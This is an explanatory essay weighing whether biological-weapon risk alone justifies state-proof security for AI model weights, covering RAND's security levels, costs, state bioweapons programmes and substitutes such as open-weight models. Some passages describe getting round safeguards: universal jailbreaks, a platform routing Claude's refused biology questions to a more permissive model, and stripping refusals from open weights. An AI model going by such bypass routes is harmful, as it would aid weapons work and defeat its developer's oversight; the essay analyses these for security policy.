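# Does biological risk alone justify protecting AI model weights against states?

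## What is state-proof weight security, and what would it cost?

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. A developer produces them by training the model on thousands of specialised chips, and anyone who copies them can run and modify the model without the developer. State-proof weight security is protection meant to stop a leading state that has made stealing the weights a top priority. The term is somewhat overstated, since no system is proof against everything. As of December 2026, no leading AI company has such protection, and building it would take years and a great deal of money.

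Advocates of state-proof weight security often argue that a stolen model could help someone make a biological weapon. They also argue that it could help its new owner break into computers, automate AI research or overtake a rival power. Whether the biological risk alone justifies the expense depends on how much of that risk the security would remove and how much it would cost.

The weights are a large file. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND estimated that a frontier model (one at or near the leading edge) takes up terabytes. RAND studied the weights rather than the training data or program code because the weights combine every expensive input: computing power, data and improvements in method. Reported training costs at the time were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Costs have risen since. *Sovereign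 by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI capability, cites estimates in the hundreds of millions of dollars for a 2026 frontier training programme, and a trend that takes single training runs past $1 billion by 2027. A thief avoids this expense and, by RAND's account, needs only computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (the structure it had before training), which the weights themselves may reveal.

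Stealing a model's weights lets the thief avoid the controls a company has over its own service. When someone asks a commercial chatbot for help with a weapon, the company has already trained the model to refuse. It can also filter questions and answers, close the account, and withdraw or retrain the model if the safeguards prove weak. A thief can retrain the stolen copy until it stops refusing, and run it without filters or monitoring. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by an international group of experts, compares stolen weights with open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download. Stolen weights may be worse, because they come from more capable models on average and the thief faces none of the legal, commercial or reputational pressure that restrains a company.

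Once a state has stolen a model's weights, no one can recall the copy. The state may sell, leak or publish the weights, or lose them to another thief. This matters a good deal to the biological argument, because the group that would use the model for a weapon need not be the state that stole it.

A thief still has to pay to run a stolen model. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers what happens if developers improve performance mainly by spending more computing power on each answer. If training stayed at about the scale of GPT-4 while the computing used to run the model grew a hundredfold, the thief would save only the training cost, which is falling about fourfold a year, and would still have to pay the much larger cost of running the model. This argument is strongest for a thief who wants to serve millions of users. A team working on one weapon needs far fewer answers,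 so running costs offer less protection in the biological case than in the commercial one.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there had been no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND counts at least one leak, and arguably two, in which a developer permanently lost control of one of the most capable models of its time. The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that weights are safe, because most advanced intrusions go undetected for years. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed also said the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

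### The five security levels

The terms used in this debate also come from RAND's report. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, then described five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the strongest attacker it should stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Who that includes |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers; mass attacks with no particular target |
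| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Skilled individuals; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Leading criminal hackers, well-resourced terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | Standard operations of the leading state hackers | Many intelligence agencies; operations that a top cyber power can mount more than 100 times a year |
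| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | The handful of operations that such a state ranks highest |

SL4 is the first level that covers attacks by states, so protection at SL4 or above is state-level security, but only SL5 is state-proof. RAND is also more cautious about SL5. It says a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely thwart" its attackers, but one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of them.

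Terrorist organisations, even well-resourced ones, are in the SL3 row. SL3 is therefore enough to address the worry that a terrorist group will hack an AI company and steal a model that helps with pathogens, and it costs far less than SL5. A biological argument for going beyond SL3 has to involve a state, either because the state wants the weapon itself or because it steals the model and the model then spreads to others.

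*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a non-profit group called the SL5 Task Force, describes the attacker at the top of the scale as an operation comparable to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge. They spend years on one target with a budget of up to $1 billion, and they use infrastructure and access that their state has built up over decades. The $1 billion understates the attacker's resources, because a state has already paid for many of its tools and, as RAND points out, can reuse them at little extra cost.

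SL3 mostly requires what a very careful company would do anyway, which is to keep the weights in a few central places, give few people access, limit those people to narrow software interfaces, watch for odd behaviour and maintain two independent layers of defence. At SL4, RAND no longer treats software or general-purpose hardware as trustworthy at the critical points, so the security guarantees must come from specialised hardware, which may mean arranging data centres differently. SL4 also requires four independent layers of defence and confidential computing, which protects data inside the chip while it is being processed. SL5 requires eight layers and suppliers that are in-house or extremely reliable. When the weights are not in production use, they must stay on a network with no outside connection, and RAND says this isolation should meet the standard the United States requires for its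 most closely held secrets.

Model weights are easier to protect because the files are so large. Frontier weights fill terabytes while a written answer is tiny, so a physical cap on how fast data can leave a secure room can let answers out and keep the weights in. At a hypothetical cap of 100 kilobytes a second, one terabyte would take about 116 days to leave. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about this measure, with some calling it incredibly useful and nearly painless and others calling it ineffective and ruinous to legitimate work.

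The experts disagreed more deeply about the upper levels as a whole. At the extremes, some held that the SL3 measures already suffice against every attacker, and others that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. If either view is right, spending on SL5 would not be justified, because a company would be buying protection that it already had or that nobody can have.

### Where companies stand

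On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic. *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), a summary by the Israeli news site ynet, rates both companies at security level 3 (SL3) or slightly below. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter. But Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts both companies below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former US National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times that neither was fully at SL3.

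Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a fair complaint about precision, and it leaves doubt about whether the company meets SL3, but it gives little reason to think the company meets SL4. In an August 2026 risk report, Faisal recounts, Anthropic itself placed two groups "out of scope" for its current safeguards: sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who use chains of previously unknown software flaws. It said its security for models at or above the level of Claude Opus 4 was not good enough and that no frontier developer met that bar.

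Earlier assessments agree. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, found that AI projects "fall far short of state-proof security". Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal from the American think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), wrote that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against a capable state's priority operations. A breach by a much smaller group offers some further evidence. In September 2026 researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India, broke into OpenAI with the help of an Anthropic model, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. Stealing a company's weights is much harder than entering its systems, but 1,000 specialists backed by a state would also be far more capable than a handful of researchers.

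### The cost bar

The expected benefits of a security measure must exceed its cost bar, which is the money spent plus the losses from slower research and reduced openness. For state-proof security, the cost bar is only what moving from SL3 to SL5 adds to that total. Companies have ordinary commercial reasons to keep criminals out, so an assessment of the biological argument should exclude both the costs and the benefits of that protection.

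Only one published estimate puts the cost of SL5 in dollars. IFP proposes that the US government and private firms jointly build full-scale SL5 data centres, which it says would take "tens of billions in funding". This figure is loose and covers whole facilities. *Sovereign by necessity?* puts the capital cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at close to $40 billion, and of a cluster of 100,000 AI chips at $3 billion to $5 billion. Most of IFP's figure could therefore be for chips and power equipment that a company would have bought anyway. IFP does not say what share is for security, but as a hypothetical example, if security added a tenth to the cost of a $40 billion site, it would add $4 billion, and if it added half, $20 billion. The total also depends on the number of sites, because a company that serves a model from many data centres must either secure each one that holds the weights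 or move the model into fewer.

There appears to be no public cost estimate for SL4. RAND describes its security levels but says only that cost and effort "rise significantly" from one to the next. An estimate would be useful because SL4 might keep out most state operations for much less than SL5 would cost.

Estimates of time are easier to find than estimates of money, and they broadly agree. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and expected some of the measures to take years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also says that securing hardware supply chains and facilities would take years. IFP wants a coordinated government effort over two to three years, and warns that if national security depended on this protection tomorrow, the country would still be years from having it. Thiergart and colleagues aim to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029 and say work must start now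 to meet that date. Once the groundwork exists, they want a company to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

Chips cause part of the delay, because today's AI chips lack some of the protections that SL5 needs and manufacturers have to design those in before production begins. Buildings add to it. The draft standard calls for windowless enclosures with shielding against stray electronic signals, guarded double-door entrances and no wireless devices. Nobody can make these changes quickly after a test shows that a new model is dangerous. To be ready in time, a company has to start before it has proof of danger, so it may end up paying for security it doesn't need. The Task Force proposes buying the slow items first and deciding later whether to activate SL5.

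State-proof security would also place heavy demands on staff. The draft standard sorts employees into five grades of sensitivity. All of them complete a long disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and the company screens them again every 13 to 18 months. Employees in the upper grades must report foreign contacts and give notice of travel, and those in the top grade must also accept restrictions on later employment. Only people in the top grade may enter the secure areas without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. AI companies recruit worldwide, so these rules would narrow the pool they hire from and might drive some people away. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit authorised access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, but others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. There is no published estimate of what any of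 these measures would cost.

Slower research may be the largest drawback, and nobody has published an estimate of how much slower it would be. Under the draft standard, researchers could not write and run code interactively next to the weights. They would have to test and cryptographically sign every program before running it there. Much of the work on a frontier model, including training, fine-tuning and studying how the model works inside, requires direct access to the weights. Thiergart and colleagues try to limit the slowdown with a second, less strict zone for quick experiments, though that zone is also cut off from outside networks. They also concede that their limits on moving data between sites might rule out training one model across several locations, a question their draft leaves open.

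SL5 would also make it harder to sell access to a model. Companies earn money by letting customers use their models over the internet, and RAND thought in 2024 that defending an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state was infeasible with standard tools. SL5 also puts security well ahead of keeping a service running, so engineers might not be allowed to connect the equipment they need to diagnose an urgent fault. The draft standard largely avoids the problem by describing a network for training, development and internal use. Its primary use case is a company close to automating AI research, where the authors expect most of a model's value to come from work inside the company. But a model that raises biological concerns may well be one that millions of customers use every day, and isolating it the same way would cost far more.

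An isolated network would also make it harder for independent researchers to examine a model closely and for foreign governments to learn what a company is building. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* asks whether security might be harmful on balance because it restricts international visibility. If states slow down or keep agreements only when they can check on one another, losing that visibility also harms security. This loss has no monetary estimate either, and one may not be possible.

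Finally, a company could probably not do all this alone. RAND expects that SL5 will need help from the national security community, and according to the draft standard, private background checks may be too weak for the kind of attacker it is meant to stop. IFP goes further and proposes government-owned facilities run in partnership with companies, modeled on the US national laboratories. Some readers will see closer government involvement as a benefit, but it is at least partly a drawback for a company that has foreign staff and customers and wants to publish. It would also give one government considerable influence over who may use the most capable models.

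The sources for these costs are not independent. Nevo, who wrote the IFP proposal, also led the RAND study that created the scale. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) shares several contributors with that study and discloses that some of its authors work for a firm that could profit from its recommendations. This is common in a young field and does not make the estimates wrong, but nearly every figure comes from people who favour the spending. Critics who think the cost is prohibitive have not published their own figures.

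Gekker and colleagues asked experts to rate areas of AI security by importance, then adjusted the ratings for the effort required and for how much others were already doing. Confidential computing ranked fourth for importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights ranked eighth. Neither was among the ten most cost-effective areas after the adjustment. A library of security resources came first on that list, and enhanced background checks for staff came tenth. The scoring workshop had only 14 participants, and it measured cost as effort, not dollars. Still, the results suggest that experts who value confidential computing and tamper-proof modules also regard them as hard to get.

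### One reason or several

Weighing biological risk against this cost requires an estimate of a model's uplift, which is how much more likely or able someone is to cause harm with the model than with other means, such as textbooks, hired scientists or models that are free to download. Two thresholds of uplift matter most. A model crosses the known-weapon threshold when it significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use an existing type of biological or chemical weapon. This increases the number of people who can do what specialists already can. A model crosses the novel-weapon threshold when it can replace the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon of catastrophic potential. This raises the worst harm that groups with money, laboratories and patience could cause. Some AI companies' safety policies tie their security commitments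 to thresholds of this kind.

Let *C* be the extra cost of moving from SL3 to SL5, and let *B* with a label be the expected harm of one kind that the move would prevent. Biological risk justifies the move by itself only if

*B*(biological) > *C*.

A bundled case, which adds up the benefits of one measure against several harms before comparing them with its cost, needs only

*B*(biological) + *B*(cyber) + *B*(AI research) + *B*(rivalry) > *C*.

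The second condition, which lets several reasons together justify the cost, is easier to meet. It is also the natural one for a government or company deciding whether to build a secure data centre, because the centre protects the same file whatever a thief means to do with it, and its owner pays for it once. But lawmakers or companies that give biological weapons as the only reason for a law or policy are in effect committed to the first condition, that this one reason must justify the whole cost. So is anyone who tells a sceptic that biological risk is reason enough.

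## Would the states it keeps out need a stolen model to make biological weapons?

The usual fear about AI and biological weapons concerns individuals and small groups rather than states. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on analysing the risks of frontier AI, describes this fear by distinguishing people who know how to make a biological weapon from people who want to use one. Hardly anyone belongs to both groups, but a capable model could give would-be attackers the skills they lack. SL3 should already keep those attackers out, though, and the states that SL5 is meant to stop can hire biologists with those skills.

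The extra security can therefore reduce biological risk only by denying a model to a state that wants it for its own weapons, or by preventing second-hand spread, in which stolen weights pass from the state to others. The biological benefit has two matching parts:

*B*(biological) = *B*(the thief's own weapons) + *B*(second-hand spread).

This assumes that companies reach SL3. Until they do, a terrorist group might be able to steal a model on its own, which is a good reason to finish the work on SL3 but doesn't justify SL5.

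### What states can already do

The Soviet Union ran a biological weapons programme without AI. The programme lasted more than six decades, employed tens of thousands of people and probably produced effective munitions, according to Cross and Carus's *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (2025), a study of why states take up these weapons. It continued even after the Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, in 1975. A rich and determined state can evidently train the experts it needs.

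Cross and Carus count about two dozen countries that have had organised biological weapons programmes since 1900, with never more than ten at once. Most programmes had fewer than 100 staff and never produced an effective weapon. Only the Soviet Union and the United States are known to have developed the means to spread biological agents on a large scale. It is hard to tell how many of the others failed for lack of skill and how many never tried very hard. A stolen model could make up only for the lack of skill.

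The U.S. Department of State's *2025 Arms Control Treaty Compliance Report* (2025), which covers 2024, concludes that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes and are violating the Biological Weapons Convention. It finds that Iran has not abandoned its intention to research biological agents for offensive purposes. It also finds that China had an offensive programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s, may not have fully dismantled it, and has since done toxin research with possible military uses. It does not conclude that China has an offensive programme today.

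The *Annual Threat Assessment* (U.S. Intelligence Community, March 2026) also describes how well each of the four states can hack. The table combines the two documents, and its last column is an inference from them.

| State | US finding on biological weapons | US view of its hackers | What a stolen model might add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Offensive programme, highly capable | Advanced and persistent | Little for known weapons; perhaps speed in work on new ones |
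| China | Past programme; recent toxin research raises concerns | The most active and persistent threat to US networks | Little, given its own scientists |
| North Korea | Dedicated national offensive programme | Sophisticated and agile | Possibly expertise it lacks |
| Iran | Still intends to do offensive research | Effective against poorly defended targets | Possibly expertise, if it could get past SL3 at all |

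Most states whose hackers are good enough to make SL5 necessary have plenty of scientists. North Korea is the main exception, but the U.S. Department of State says it has had some biological weapons capability since at least the 1960s. A model that crosses only the known-weapon threshold would therefore offer these governments little. They would gain more from one that crosses the novel-weapon threshold, because it could replace experts who are scarce even in a large country.

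These findings deserve some caution because intelligence agencies have a poor record of assessing biological weapons programmes. Cross and Carus recall that the Allies overestimated Germany's programme in the Second World War and had no idea how large Japan's was, and that the United States later grossly underestimated the Soviet one. A small programme looks almost exactly like civilian research. Other states may have programmes that nobody has noticed, and those would probably be small, with fewer experts.

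### Why states hold back

A state that has biological weapons won't necessarily use them. Japan's attacks on China during the Second World War are still the only large-scale use of such weapons. Cross and Carus think this is mainly because they have little military value. A pandemic agent is unpredictable and indiscriminate, so a government that released one would have to expect it to reach its own people. Cross and Carus suspect that COVID-19 made this harder to ignore. France, Britain and the United States gave up their programmes and relied on nuclear weapons for deterrence instead.

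Fear of punishment probably restrains some states too. The U.S. Intelligence Community expects that more countries may seek weapons of mass destruction if they come to doubt that the rest of the world would impose credible consequences. The treaty is a weaker restraint. It binds 189 countries but has no independent body to inspect them (Prior 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). Russia and North Korea are both members. Scholars disagree about how much the moral taboo behind the treaty matters. Cross and Carus give it a supporting role and argue that states found it easy to renounce weapons they had little use for.

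According to the U.S. Intelligence Community, most states with chemical or biological weapons programmes developed them for tactical purposes such as targeted killings and special military operations. An article in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, likewise calls biological weapons primarily a tool of assassination. A security service doesn't need a frontier model to poison a dissident, and preventing such murders could not by itself justify spending tens of billions of dollars on data centres. But in the same assessment, the Intelligence Community expects some states to keep investing in large-scale capabilities, including production and delivery systems.

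Restraint might also weaken as the technology improves. If states avoid these weapons because they are hard to control, a model that helped control them could lead those states to reconsider. Cross and Carus reject such arguments as technological determinism, the belief that states adopt whatever technology allows. They point out that the number of state programmes has fallen while the life sciences have made enormous progress. This is good evidence about the past few decades, but weaker evidence about models that could do the work of a weapons scientist, because no government had access to one during the period they studied.

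### A group that had money and still failed

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, is the best-known example of a non-state group that tried and failed to make biological weapons. In the early 1990s it had scientifically trained members, its own laboratories and plenty of money. It tried to produce botulinum toxin and anthrax, and in 1993 it sprayed anthrax bacteria from the roof of one of its Tokyo buildings. Nobody is known to have fallen ill, partly because the cult had used a harmless vaccine strain. Aum then turned to chemical weapons, and in March 1995 it released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people.

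Aum had the intent and the money but lacked expertise, the combination that worries people about AI. A knowledgeable adviser might have spotted some of its mistakes, but it is less clear whether advice would have been enough. An article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs argues that access to technology was not the main obstacle in past programmes run by states or groups, and that people have predicted since the 1980s that each new technology would let amateurs make these weapons. Aum was also secretive and badly organised, problems that a model cannot easily fix.

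SL3 should be enough to stop a modern cult like Aum Shinrikyo from breaking into an AI company. The lack of SL5 would help such a cult only if a state stole the model first and the weights then reached the cult.

### Programmes that lack experts

The claim that states gain little is most convincing for Russia and least convincing for a poorer state with an ambitious programme and few specialists. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. This was not a finding that the model could help, and Anthropic attributed the uncertainty to the limits of its tests. Still, the company that knew the model best would not say that such a state would gain nothing, and developers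 have since released stronger models.

North Korea fits this description better than any other known case. The U.S. Intelligence Community reports that North Korean hackers spy to fill gaps in the regime's weapons programmes, and that the regime places workers with false credentials inside foreign companies, which helps it get round strong technical defences. North Korea already steals weapons knowledge, so it would have an obvious use for a model that contains a lot of it.

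A model could also make a programme easier to hide. Foreign intelligence services can detect large military programmes by their dedicated units, training exercises and unusual facilities, and such programmes employ many people who might defect. If a model did the work of some of those people, a serious programme could stay small. A state trying to keep its programme secret would also have a reason to want its own copy of the weights, since a foreign company may read the questions sent to its commercial chatbot.

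Some evidence suggests that weapons makers already use AI in place of specialists. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described a cell in northern Yemen that used Anthropic's coding tool instead of human software engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The cell test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and asked Claude within hours what had gone wrong. Guidance software is close to a best case for AI, though, because a model can write and simulate it entirely on a computer. Biological work needs laboratories, materials and repeated physical tests. The U.S. Department of State thinks that even China probably cannot make complex scientific equipment without Western innovation, and stolen weights would not fix a shortage of equipment.

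### What Anthropic observed

Anthropic also described five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. These cases are the most direct public evidence that state-linked researchers want help from American frontier models.

Three of the cases involved viruses. In the first, in May 2026, Anthropic's safety filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. A military institute was to carry out the research, which aimed to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease, more transmissible and better able to evade immunity. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not sell its models. The platform's developer later arranged for a more permissive model to receive the questions Claude refused. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the developer returned within days, and Claude went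 on to help edit the project's research papers. In the second case, a researcher spent several weeks planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters limited the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. In the third, a customer of a reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour for a state-associated laboratory that studies the family of viruses that includes smallpox. That project aimed to weaken a virus, but Anthropic judged that the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one.

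The remaining two cases involved toxins. One researcher built a catalogue of venom components and a system for designing new ones, for a state-supported project to find painkillers and other medicines. Another redesigned toxins for a national research programme, also with largely medical aims, and told Claude to describe some of the materials vaguely in progress reports. The filters let most of this work through because Anthropic designed them to keep novices away from known weapons, and these researchers were experts working on something new.

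Anthropic did not observe anyone making a weapon and does not claim that the scientists intended harm. It found signs of active laboratory work in the bird flu case and inferred from later papers that the chikungunya project had gone beyond a funding proposal. It withheld the names of the countries and institutions, so outsiders cannot check its judgement. It also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company says the cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat that Claude has made worse.

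The scientists' stated aims don't settle whether their work serves a weapons programme, even if they are sincere. Anthropic notes that the Soviet programme employed thousands of researchers who believed their work was basic or defensive because their superiors had not told them its purpose. A medical project may be purely medical, or it may supply a weapons programme without its staff knowing.

These people reached Claude through resellers, disguised connections and accounts under false identities, not through stolen weights. The cases are evidence that state-linked scientists find frontier models useful, even in states that have their own biologists. They are much weaker evidence for SL5, which would have stopped none of these people. At most, they suggest why a state might also want the weights, since filters blocked some of the riskiest requests and a stolen copy would have no filters.

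### How stolen weights could reach a terrorist group

Second-hand spread is the only route by which SL5 protects against the people in the usual biological fear. It requires several events in turn. A state steals the weights, the weights leave its control, a group obtains them and gets the model running, and the group succeeds with a weapon when it would otherwise have failed. The benefit of preventing this is roughly

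*B*(second-hand spread) = *P*(theft) × *P*(spread) × *P*(access) × *P*(success because of the model) × harm,

where *P*(theft) is the amount by which SL5 lowers the chance of a theft, and each later probability assumes that the earlier events have happened. If all four figures were one in five, to take a hypothetical example, the extra security would prevent one such attack for every 625 times that a company faced this risk. A pandemic could be so destructive that a long chain like this would still matter, but one very weak link can make the whole product negligible.

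No state is publicly confirmed to have stolen frontier model weights, but states and criminals do steal comparable things. Anthropic describes Russian-linked hackers who took the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system, and criminals who copied more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider. According to the U.S. Intelligence Community, a group linked to Iran claimed in March 2026 to have extracted 50 terabytes from an American medical technology company. These victims probably lacked the strict limits on outgoing data that SL3 companies might have, but the incidents show that size alone does not protect a file. Given companies' current security, theft by a capable state is plausible.

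A state that stole a model seems unlikely to give or sell it to terrorists. Bain and Cirincione (2006) reported in *Exaggerating the Threat of Bioterrorism* that no state was known to have helped a non-state group obtain biological weapons. That finding is old, but the reasons behind it still apply. A government that fears a pandemic does not want to arm people who hope to cause one, and it would also be giving away a model that is valuable to it for other purposes. A sale to another state is easier to imagine. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, used them to build Pakistan's nuclear programme, and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. North Korea, which earns at least $1 billion a year from cryptocurrency theft and other financial crime, might sell a stolen model.

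Accidents and insiders are a greater worry. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, notes that the anthrax in the letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001 apparently came from a US biodefence laboratory and was far better than anything terrorists could have made. The group cites the attacks as a reason not to exaggerate what terrorists can do. The attacks also show that a state's most dangerous material can escape through someone with access to it. Something similar happened with AI in March 2023, when someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began giving them to approved researchers. But Meta had shared the weights fairly widely, and a state would guard a stolen frontier model much more closely.

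The closest precedent is a leak of hacking tools. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers tried to auction tools it said came from the US National Security Agency. Few people bid, and in April 2017 the group published a large collection of them for free. One tool exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows that Microsoft had fixed a month earlier, though many users had not installed the update. Four weeks after the release, the WannaCry ransomware used that flaw to infect more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted hospitals across England.

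WannaCry shows that secrets can escape from one of the best-protected organisations in the world and cause harm within weeks. It is a weaker example of a state's tools reaching criminals, because the American and British governments blamed North Korea for the attack. But ordinary criminals also adopted the exploit it used, including to mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers. A leak of model weights would be worse in one respect, because nobody could fix every copy of a model as Microsoft could fix Windows.

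If a state sells stolen weights privately, only the buyer gets them, but if someone publishes them, every group in the world can try to use them at once. Many individuals couldn't afford to run a frontier model, but a group with Aum's money and a single weapon to work on probably could. Methods can also spread without anyone stealing a model. Anthropic reports that it first saw a method for running largely automated cyberattacks in a suspected state campaign in 2025. By the following summer, it says, the method had spread to every kind of attacker it investigated, and free software now reproduces much of it.

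The last step is for a group to succeed because of the model, and here the comparison with WannaCry fails. Someone who downloads a hacking tool can use it the same day, while someone who downloads a model still needs materials, a laboratory and practical skill. The group must also want to cause mass death. Cross and Carus think only apocalyptic groups are likely to attempt harm on the scale of a pandemic, and report that exhaustive searches have found none today. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), a study of how smaller wars could combine with AI, separates the number of attempts from the chance that each succeeds, and considers whether AI might raise either one. A leaked model could encourage groups that would otherwise never have tried, so the lack of suitable groups now is only partly reassuring. No real attack provides evidence for this last step, and the relevant studies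 of uplift are experiments with volunteers or tests of the models themselves.

Since the states that can defeat SL3 mostly have their own biologists, the biological case for SL5 depends mainly on second-hand spread, and in particular on that last step. The stolen model has to enable someone to build a catastrophic weapon they couldn't build without it. If the same group could get equivalent help from a model that is free to download, or by tricking a commercial chatbot, keeping the weights away from states would prevent very little of the harm.

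## Are there easier ways to get the same help than stealing weights?

Keeping weights away from an attacker prevents only the harm that the attacker couldn't do some other way. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a group has a 1% chance of making a working weapon with textbooks and hired help, a 10% chance with a stolen frontier model, and a 9% chance with a model that anyone can download. The stolen model seems to add nine percentage points. But a group that couldn't get it would use the free one, so protecting the weights lowers the chance by only one point. The last link in the chain for second-hand spread is therefore

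*P*(success because of the model) = *P*(success with the stolen model) − *P*(success with the best alternative).

An attacker could download an open-weight model, trick a company's own service into helping, use a model that someone has trained to imitate a better one, or get a job that comes with unfiltered access. None of these requires stealing the closed model's weights, so SL5 would do little to prevent them.

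### Models that are free to download

An open-weight model is the closest substitute for a stolen one, because its user also has a private copy that nobody can take back. Its main disadvantage is that it is less capable than the best closed models.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models trail closed ones. For each open model, he found the day when a publicly available closed model first reached its score on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

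Other estimates are similar or somewhat longer. The research organisation Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, and found it about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). The lag also varies by subject. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found GLM-5.2 four months behind on a set of narrow hacking tasks, whereas open models had been six to ten months behind in 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a longer lag for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

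None of these figures measures help with biological weapons. The nearest public evidence is CAISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with several closed models, which covered science and hacking.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Best closed model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 95.5% |
| Science olympiad problems | 74.5% | 83.0% |
| Hacking challenges | 39.3% | 70.5% |
| Building attacks on a web browser's code | 21.4% | 57.2% |

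The open model was close to the best closed one at answering science questions and far behind at hacking. If it is also close at giving biological help, a thief who wants that help gains much less from stealing the closed model, rather than using the free one, than a thief who wants a hacking tool. This evidence is only suggestive, because scores near 100% hide differences between models, and answering an exam question is very different from guiding someone through months of laboratory work.

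In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models, although CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. SaferAI, a non-profit, gave it biology tasks that could serve either research or weapons. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the model refused none of them and was only a few months behind the leading closed models. If an open model does refuse, anyone who runs it can remove the refusals.

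The chikungunya project, whose refused questions went to a more permissive model, is a real example of this kind of substitution.

### Getting round a company's safeguards

A jailbreak is a way of wording requests so that a model gives answers its developer meant to block. Anthropic is most concerned about universal jailbreaks, which get detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a field. One skilled person can find such a jailbreak and publish it for anyone with an account to use.

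A jailbreak is less useful to an attacker than a private copy because the company still controls the model. Anthropic uses filters that block answers as the model writes them, and more powerful ones that look for jailbreak attempts afterwards. It can also switch a model off, which nobody could do to a stolen or downloaded copy. Khawam (2026) describes one shutdown in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign person use two of its models. The company couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers worldwide.

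How hard it is to find a jailbreak depends partly on how much a company is willing to inconvenience legitimate biologists. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes retraining the company's filter to block fewer harmless questions. Anthropic checked that the new version would still generally catch harmful requests and research that could contribute to a weapon. A more accurate filter need not be weaker, but a company that sells to scientists will always be under pressure to let more through.

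### Imitating a model from its answers

A developer can train a cheaper model on the answers of a better one, a practice called distillation. In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warned that Chinese companies were doing this to American models on an industrial scale. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* identifies them as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies described fraudulent accounts, resellers that hide where a request comes from, and systems that automatically switch routes when a company blocks one. They called distillation the core of how these companies build models and said it was "likely with Chinese government awareness", which does not mean that the government directed it. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy dismissed the allegations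 as an attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies answered requests for comment.

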